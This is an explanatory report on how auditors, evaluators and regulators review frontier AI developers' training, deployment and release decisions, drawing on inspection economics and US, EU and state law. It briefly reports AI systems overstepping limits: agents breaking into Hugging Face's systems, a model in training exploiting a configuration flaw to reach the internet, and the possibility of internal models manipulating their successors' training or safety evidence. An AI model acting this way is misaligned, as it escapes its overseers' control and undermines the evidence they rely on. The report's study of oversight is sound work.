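# How outside auditors and regulators review AI developers' safety decisions before they are made

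## The decisions developers make and when an outsider could review them

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to keep training, to use internally or to release to customers. In an outside review, someone the developer does not control, such as a regulator, an auditor or a non-profit that tests models, examines one of these decisions or the evidence behind it. The review can happen before the decision, when it can still change the outcome, or afterwards, when it can only assign blame or influence the next decision.

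Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it has a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### The basic terms

Developers write down their own rules for these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or make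 a new decision. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks of its models and the adequacy of its safeguards. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. A safety case is more structured and argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long relied on safety cases. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet from its test environment, and cite failed attempts to break out as evidence.

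An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as by scoring it on how many hacking tasks it completes. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor might check whether the monitoring system described in a company's risk report was actually running. In a regulatory inspection, an official with legal powers examines the company. For example, a state agency can legally compel it to hand over its test records.

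### From training run to release

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A developer makes at least five kinds of decision during these stages, and it can make a sixth kind, about the rules themselves, at any time. The public could see most of these decisions being made about OpenAI's model Astra in 2026.

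A developer's first decisions are about training. It decides to start a run and then must keep deciding whether to continue, because the model's abilities grow during the run. Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run.

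The next month, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it had built a version of this requirement into its computers. Raj (2026) describes the system in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job in which a model acts as an agent needs a link to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room, and each time it requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room itself fails, the model produces nothing. This is a gate that OpenAI operates on itself. A gate is a rule under which a decision cannot take effect until a reviewer has agreed or a waiting period has passed.

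Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, often before the public knows it exists. The developer may not announce it, and the start may be hard to date because a model can move gradually from a test environment into daily work. When that happens, someone has to decide how much the model may access.

Developers also judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of research jobs on hold until it could move them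 to more secure systems.

Such judgements rarely rest on measurement alone. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessment than it would like. A second opinion would be especially useful for a decision like this.

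Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure. An internal team first tests for dangerous capabilities. If it finds them, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. Outsiders can help at either stage, but the developer chooses when and in how much depth.

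Release is the most visible decision, but it isn't always a single event. A company can offer a model to a few trusted customers first, or make it refuse certain requests from the general public.

Finally, a developer can change the safety framework. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. An amendment can settle a threshold judgement before anyone has tested a model. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) revised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the revision, Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. This definition may well be sensible, but it determines what counts as danger, and a reviewer who checks only whether the company followed its policy would have no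 reason to question it. Amendments also matter outside the company because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for their own rules.

### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board.

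There is one exception to this order. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership receives this advice and makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

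It is less clear how stable these arrangements are. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework. It now also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

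Although their procedures differ, both companies leave final decisions to executives who are also responsible for commercial results. Neither company's framework lets an outsider make a final decision.

### Four positions a reviewer can hold

The strongest position a reviewer can hold is a veto, which means the developer cannot proceed without the reviewer's consent. Anthropic's trust comes closest to this in the exceptional case just described, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

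An outsider can also conduct a prior review, which means finishing an examination and advising the developer before it decides. The developer remains free to disregard the advice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to examine Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Whether such advice affects the decision depends on how persuasive the findings are and whether they arrive while a delay would still cause little disruption.

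A review that comes after a decision may still influence it if the developer knows the review is coming. When Anthropic commissions an outside review of a risk report, it sends the report to the reviewer within one week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By the time the reviewer receives the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. (Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.) The reviewer cannot directly change that approval, but the executives may decide differently because they know a competent outsider will read their reasoning and publish an opinion of it. This report uses "anticipatory discipline" to mean a change in a developer's decision made because the developer expects an outsider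 to examine that decision, or because an outsider examines it before it is final.

Outsiders have the least influence over a decision when they investigate it after an incident. It is then too late to change that decision, though a lawsuit can be costly enough to change what the company does next. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

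A reviewer's position depends on the decision in question, so one organisation can hold several of these positions at once. Testers who get a model in the last week before release are advising on the release, but they are reviewing training and internal deployment after the fact. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with four evaluators could bring some outsiders in earlier. METR, for example, is to assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR reports its findings during the run, it could advise OpenAI on whether to continue.

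### Why release is the easiest decision to review

A developer releases a model on a specific date, and by then the model is more or less finished, so an outsider can test it through much the same interface that customers will use. The developer also usually publishes some of its test results in a document called a system card. If it releases the model against advice, people will notice.

Training is harder for an outsider to review because the model changes from week to week and the work consists of many separate jobs. OpenAI's engineers ran into the same difference when they built Control Room. According to Raj, the company explained that its research jobs are decentralised and change often, whereas the systems that serve models to customers are more centralised and already had a way to take a model down. If the company's own staff find research harder to track than products, an outsider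 with a few days of access is unlikely to do better.

Internal deployment is even harder to see from outside, and it is becoming more important. OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post. The same report describes an incident on 20 September in which a model still in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access, without any customer having to use it.

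Another, slower danger comes from companies' increasing use of unreleased models to do AI research, including research on the next model. In its policy, Anthropic warns that these models could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained, and even the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A review at release would then rely on evidence that an earlier, unreviewed model had helped to produce. Anthropic does not say this has happened, but the possibility explains why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment and how a company makes its safety decisions, as well as its public products.

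Anthropic's policy applies to some internal models. Its risk reports must cover at least any internal model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research as of the report's coverage date. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days run from the company's own determination, and the model may have been in use for some time before that, so the public learns of a decision already in effect.

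### Four questions for every form of review

The first question about any review is which decision it covers and when it takes place. A thorough examination of a model the week before release may do nothing about how the company used that model in the preceding months.

The reviewer's access matters just as much, because someone who has only the finished model can test its behaviour but cannot tell whether the company's monitoring works. Depending on the task, the four evaluators in OpenAI's November agreements are to have access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and to speak with the engineers responsible.

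What happens after an outsider objects also matters. The developer might have to stop, answer in writing, or put up with published criticism, or it might not have to do anything.

The last question, whether outside review is known to have changed any decision, is the hardest to answer. A company may quietly drop a plan because it expects criticism, which leaves little for outsiders to find. It may also credit outside advice when it announces a delay it had already decided on. The best evidence would be a record of what the developer planned before the review, what the reviewer told it, and what the developer did next.

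## How the expectation of review changes a decision

Few companies in any industry leave a full record of how a review affected their plans. There is better evidence on the broader question of how people and organisations behave when they know an outsider will examine their work. Most of this evidence comes from road building, factory inspection, banking and laboratory psychology.

Review can change a decision in at least five ways. The company may fear that the reviewer will catch it doing something wrong. It may reason more carefully because it has to write down its reasons for a critical reader. It may learn something from the reviewer in time to use it. A required review step may delay the decision. The company's own safety staff may also win more arguments because they can cite an outside reviewer. These effects fail for different reasons, so a form of review that is good at producing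 one may not produce another at all.

### Fear of detection

Economists have a simple model of inspection. Suppose a developer can gain an amount *c* by cutting a corner, for example by starting a training run before its monitoring is ready. Let *p* be the chance that someone inspects the run, *d* the chance that the inspector finds the fault, and *S* everything the developer loses if that happens. A developer that cares only about money complies when

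*p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *c*

The terms are multiplied together, so a very low value for one can offset high values for the others. An inspection that is certain to happen still does little if inspectors rarely recognise the fault, or if nothing happens to the companies they catch.

The timing of the inspection affects *S*. If an inspector arrives before the run, they can make the developer do the work it skipped, so the developer loses what it gained by skipping the work and also pays the penalty. An inspector who arrives afterwards can only impose the penalty. In the invented example below, skipping the work is worth $10 million to the developer, and the penalty, including lost business, is $45 million.

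| Inspection (invented numbers, $ millions) | *p* | *d* | *S* | *p* × *d* × *S* | Does the developer comply? (*c* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain is secure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 55 | 11 | Yes |
| After the gain is secure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 45 | 9 | No |
| After, but certain to happen | 1 | 0.4 | 45 | 18 | Yes |
| After and certain, but the fault is hard to find | 1 | 0.1 | 45 | 4.5 | No |

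A late audit can therefore still deter a developer that knew about it when making the decision. If the developer learns of the audit only after cutting the corner, it already has the $10 million and must decide whether to repair the fault. Repair often costs more than prevention. If it means repeating the run for $30 million, even the certain inspection in the third row, with its expected loss of $18 million, won't persuade the developer to do it. The inspection does give the developer a reason to hide the fault, because hiding it lowers *d*.

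### Road audits in Indonesia

The cleanest test of this route that I would put beside the model has nothing to do with technology.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia, each about to build a road with a government grant. After the programme awarded the grants but before building began, some villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials risked public shame and the loss of future projects, and faced a remote chance of prosecution.

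To measure missing money, Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an independent estimate of what the road cost. His engineers dug ten sample holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors collected local prices and wages. Some material is lost even when nobody steals, such as sand that blows off the truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

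The share of road spending that went missing was 27.7 percent in villages without the audit warning and 19.2 percent in villages with it. The p-value was 0.058, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time if audits had no effect. The evidence was stronger when Olken included culverts and other structures built alongside the roads (29.1 against 19.9 percent). In one of his three specifications for the roads alone, however, the effect shrank to 4.8 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Overall, he estimates that the warning reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

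The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, so they cannot explain the difference. Auditors visited some villages during construction, but Olken found that the effect there did not differ significantly from the effect in villages that had so far only been warned. He concludes that the threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered, reduced the losses.

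Still, about a fifth of the money went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken attributes this to *d* and *S* remaining low. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly run tender or a missing receipt, and would not have proved theft in court. The penalty mattered too, as Olken's estimate of the missing share fell to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years.

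The audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on an audited road than on an unaudited one, and the auditors did not check who had family ties to officials. Olken leans towards the view that favouritism replaced theft, though he concedes that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

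### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

Under the model, more frequent inspection should always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those factories increased their compliance only slightly.

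The researchers blame poor targeting of the random inspections. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices, and they calculated that inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, so it deserves less confidence than the experimental result. The researchers also found that the regulator chose better than chance despite having poor information about pollution.

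An AI regulator could inspect every developer, since there are only a few. It would still have to choose which training runs, internal uses of models and safety judgements to review within each company. A reviewer who doesn't know which models a company is running can't choose to review the dangerous ones.

### When the penalty cannot match the harm

*S* has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents: letting victims sue after the harm, and setting safety requirements beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

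The case for regulation is stronger when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape being sued for it. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and could remove the risk for $40 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million, and on purely financial grounds it won't buy the safeguard. If there is also a 50% chance that victims never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to the company, its expected liability falls to $10 million. A regulator could solve this problem by requiring the safeguard in advance.

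Liability can work better than regulation, however, because a developer usually understands its own models better than an official does, and the official may demand the wrong safeguard. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that either approach can be better than the other and that using both is generally best. Prior review could make regulation work better in that combination, since the reviewer can learn some of what the developer knows before anyone is harmed.

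### Writing reasons for a critical reader

Fear of detection only affects a developer that knows or suspects it is doing something wrong. Having to explain a decision can also expose an honest mistake. While drafting the explanation, staff may imagine what a critical reader would object to, notice a gap in their own argument, and change the plan or add a safeguard before the reviewer has opened the document.

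The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that people often engage in "preemptive self-criticism" when they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they don't know. They analyse the evidence more carefully and pay particular attention to inconsistent evidence.

The effect depends heavily on those conditions. The model behind *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), an experiment on the subject, predicts that people will shift towards their audience's view if they know it and have no earlier position to defend. It predicts that people who already feel committed to a position will put their effort into justifying it. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience, and said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

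Reviews of the research support his caution. According to Hall (2015), a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability can either weaken or strengthen cognitive biases. Lerner (2003) later proposed a framework for predicting when accountability helps, has no effect or makes matters worse.

Anthropic's procedure for risk reports meets some of Tetlock's conditions. When the company has committed to an outside review, the staff who draft the report know from the start that a critic will read it. But the reviewer can object only after executives have approved the report and have a position to defend, and Tetlock's work predicts self-justification in that situation. The same objection would be more likely to succeed if the reviewer could raise it on an early draft.

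If reviewers' opinions are well known, a company can write what they want to read. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, showed that accountability sometimes led managers to stress what their key constituencies would accept, rather than the most accurate information. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes changing what analysts say they think from changing how they think. An outsider can't easily tell from a polished risk report alone which has happened.

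### Learning something in time

A reviewer may know something the developer doesn't. For this to change a decision, the reviewer has to find the problem and explain it to someone with the authority to act, early enough that a fix is still practical. A flaw in a test environment might take two days to fix before a training run, but fixing it afterwards might force the company to discard weeks of work.

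Olken's experiment offers little support for this route, since visits during construction made no detectable difference, but it is also a poor test. Officials who pad an account already know what they have done, so an auditor can't tell them anything new. Many AI safety failures involve problems the developer doesn't know about. OpenAI presumably did not know about the configuration flaw that its model exploited in September, and a capable outsider with access to the system might have spotted it first.

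Reviewers who work with several companies can also carry good practice from one to another, as far as they are allowed to disclose it. They need expertise, because a reviewer who understands the system less well than the engineers do may take up the engineers' time and tell them nothing new.

### A gate

A gate makes review certain, so *p* is 1 in the inspection model, and the review happens before the developer has secured the gain. The gate does not increase *d*, the reviewer's ability to find the fault.

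The Indonesian road programme had its own approval step, which worked badly. Villages received their money in three instalments. Before the second and third, the building team had to account for its spending at an open village meeting, and the programme released the money only if the meeting approved. Typically 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults attended, most of them from the village elite. The village head issued the invitations, so he could fill the meeting with supporters.

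Only 3 percent of these meetings led to serious action, such as demanding money back or calling for an outside audit. Although deterrence can keep objections rare, it probably doesn't explain the low rate here, because every village had the review and roughly a quarter of the money still went missing.

Olken also tried to strengthen the meetings by sending out hundreds of invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but total losses barely changed. The larger meetings reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not missing sand and rock. Olken suspects that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to argue about sand and rock. Similarly, catastrophic risk from AI threatens a great many people, but few of them have a strong individual reason to spend weeks examining a safety case.

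A developer can get around a rule that requires review before a decision. If the rule covers release, the developer can expand internal deployment instead. If it covers the start of large training runs, the developer can call a new run a continuation of an old one. Whoever writes the rule has to define the decision precisely enough to prevent this.

### Added weight for internal safety staff

Safety staff who believe a launch should wait may lose the argument to colleagues with revenue targets. An outside reviewer can help them even if the reviewer finds nothing new. The staff can tell executives that the reviewer will ask about the missing test, or that an independent expert shares their concern, and the executives may then take the concern more seriously.

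The most relevant evidence comes from banking, though it is indirect. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studies what happens when supervisors pay a bank more attention. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks through twelve districts whose boundaries date from 1913. The largest few banks in each district receive about twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and risk would predict. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank tenth in another, so the paper compares the largest banks in each district with similar banks elsewhere that supervisors watched less closely.

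In the 2019 version of their paper, which covers 1991 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues report that the closely supervised banks had 15 to 25 percent lower ratios of non-performing loans (loans not being repaid as agreed) and less volatile earnings. The difference was largest during downturns, and the banks did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This was not an experiment, and the authors acknowledge that some unmeasured difference between the banks could explain part of the result. They also cannot show how supervision produced it. They consider it plausible that supervision gives risk managers more influence inside the bank, that supervisors spread good practice, or that supervisors' requests for data push banks to build better information systems.

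A small finding from Indonesia suggests why outside backing might matter. Olken sent anonymous comment forms with some of the invitations and had a summary of the comments read out at the meeting. The forms made people no more likely to raise a corruption problem than invitations alone did, but they increased the likelihood of serious action by 1.5 percentage points. He interprets this to mean that villagers were more willing to side with a challenger once they knew that others agreed. However, the forms did not measurably reduce overall losses.

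Outside review can also weaken the position of safety staff. If a reviewer with four days and a narrow brief finds no problem, an executive can cite that result against an internal team that has worried about the model for months. The staff are better protected if the reviewer speaks to them before reaching a view and states plainly what the tests did not cover.

### Paperwork in place of safety

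Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, objected in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. He argued that the organisation responds by producing the records that auditors know how to check. The audit reassures the public, but the organisation may become very good at passing audits without doing its work any better.

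At an AI developer, a reviewer could confirm that the right committee met and that every research job had an approved safety case, even though nobody had checked whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Software such as OpenAI's Control Room can check that a job is linked to a safety case, but judging whether the argument is good takes a knowledgeable person. Preparing documents for review also takes time that engineers could spend fixing faults, and Hall lists wasted resources among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability.

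Olken's results support part of this, since many of the auditors' findings concerned procedure. But the paperwork was informative, because villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing by the engineers' separate measurements. Olken also examined whether villages had merely tidied up their accounts. The estimates suggest that they spent more on materials and labour, although this breakdown was not statistically significant.

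A bank might manage its accounting figures to please a supervisor, but it has much less control over its share price. In the banking study, the market measures pointed in the same direction as the accounts, though the statistical evidence for them was weaker.

Power's objection therefore seems strongest against reviewers who see only documents. Olken did not have to rely on paperwork, because his engineers dug holes in the roads to check how they had been built. An AI auditor could run a similar check by staging some forbidden behaviour by a model and seeing whether the company's monitoring raised an alarm.

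### What carries over to AI developers

The lesson about advance notice should carry over fairly well to AI. A developer that knows before a training run that someone will examine it has a reason to prepare, whatever the technology. There are also few enough developers that each could be certain of review, as Olken's audited villages were.

Detection is likely to be much harder with AI models than with roads. An engineer can detect missing gravel by measuring a road's thickness, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its monitors. Even in Indonesia, officials seem to have cheated where checking was difficult. They reported prices close to the true ones, which an auditor could easily look up, and the losses came from overstated quantities. A developer under review might likewise take care of everything measurable while serious risks build up in areas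 nobody can yet test.

There is also less agreement about what counts as a fault than there was in Java, where no one disputed that a village should buy the gravel it had billed for. Anthropic admitted that its threshold judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 was partly subjective. A reviewer who disagreed would have had a different opinion rather than proof of a violation, and a difference of opinion is hard to penalise. Fear of detection will probably do most to make companies keep specific promises, such as to have monitoring running on a given date or to finish tests before making a decision. On contested judgements, more depends on written reasons and on what the reviewer can teach the company.

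Deterrence works better if the developer knows exactly which rule the auditor will apply, but Tetlock's work suggests that people think harder when they cannot predict what their audience wants to hear. A reviewer could therefore publish the list of records it will check but withhold its questions about the developer's judgement.

The banking result applies least directly to AI developers. Bank supervisors are in contact with large banks throughout the year and can order changes, impose fines and restrict growth. A private evaluator that relies on a developer's invitation has none of those powers. Hirtle and colleagues also relied on data about bad loans, which are common enough to count, because outright bank failures were too rare to analyse. There are only a handful of leading AI developers and no agreed measure of how safely each one operates, so a comparable study isn't possible yet.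 Evidence on whether review changes their decisions will have to come mostly from individual cases.

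## What laws let regulators demand before a decision

US drug regulators can stop a human trial before it begins. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug and the planned trial. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or lets the trial begin sooner, according to the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025). Investigators may not give the drug to human subjects until the application takes effect.

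The company can start the trial without FDA approval if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. The FDA can put the trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. In the second case, the company has to supply the missing information before it can proceed.

Some commenters on these rules wanted holds to be harder to impose. One suggested that a hold should take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals, unless subjects' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it had designed its procedures for a system that gives reviewers little time to decide whether a study should begin.

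This rule also applies early, before a drug is first used in people. The company needs a separate FDA approval to sell it. A similar rule for AI might make a developer wait before starting a large training run or giving its own staff a new model.

No law in force in the United States or the European Union gives a regulator this power over a frontier model, the usual legal term for a general-purpose model trained with a very large amount of computing power. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer. They require companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion, and officials have used this process to decide which chatbots may launch. But the rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

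### The European Union can stop a model after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a model during training, but the notice gives it no right to delay the run.

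Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

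Under the Code, a developer writes a Model Report that describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not see the complete argument for release until people have been using the model for three weeks.

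The Code also asks for testing by qualified, independent outsiders. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, even when outsiders have done some of the testing.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an unsafe practice or a false answer.

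The Commission has sent its first binding requests for information. A company that receives one must reply, but can keep offering its model while officials read the reply. Even so, the Commission's power to withdraw a model from such a large market gives developers a strong reason to prepare a defensible report. The effect on internal deployment is likely to be weaker, because the Act's main duties begin when a model goes on the market, and a model that never leaves the company can fall outside them. The Code does ask developers to assess risk throughout a model's life.

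### California makes developers publish their plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

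The law therefore covers two important decisions but leaves both to the developer. No official has to read the framework before the company acts on it, and a developer that changes its framework significantly has 30 days after the change to publish its reasons. If the company breaks its own rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

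The developer must also publish a report on a new model before or at the moment of its release, summarising the risk assessments and describing any part outsiders played in them. A company can publish the report and open the model to customers within the same minute, which leaves the state no time to object before release.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves, and they could use a model extensively between one summary and the next. Still, the summaries give the state some information about models that the public may not know exist.

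Two other California bills deal with the reviewers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Neither version would have required developers to get an audit before training or releasing a model.

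*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation on safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### New York dropped a ban, and Illinois added audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Even under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have challenged that judgement only afterwards.

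The amended law relies on published frameworks, reports at or before release, and prompt reporting of accidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law expressly bars private citizens from suing under it.

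Illinois's SB 315 has the same framework, reporting and 72-hour rules, and its framework must address internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found no such requirement in California or New York.

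The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, and the developer must provide the material the auditor needs. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's guide to the law, states that the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The guide lists the same maximum fines as in New York.

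Illinois's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit while using an unmonitored model on its internal systems, if its framework allows that. An annual audit may also examine a decision months after the developer made it. The audit can still deter violations of the framework, because a company that has promised to test every model before internal use knows that next year's auditor can ask when it ran the tests.

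The Illinois law could also help before a decision by requiring large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously. Developers must update those employees every month on what has happened to their reports. Officers and directors receive a summary every quarter. An engineer who thinks a training run is unsafe can therefore get the concern to the board, though the run may have ended by then.

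A federal law could eventually replace some of these duties. SB 315 requires state officials to list any federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, and a developer could then satisfy the Illinois duty by meeting the federal one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In other states, Virginia has ordered a study of independent verifiers, DLA Piper reports, and a Massachusetts proposal for audits has not become law.

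The table compares these measures with the drug rule, a federal bill and a voluntary agreement, both of which the following pages describe.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Decision it touches | When the duty falls | Who reviews | Internal deployment | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
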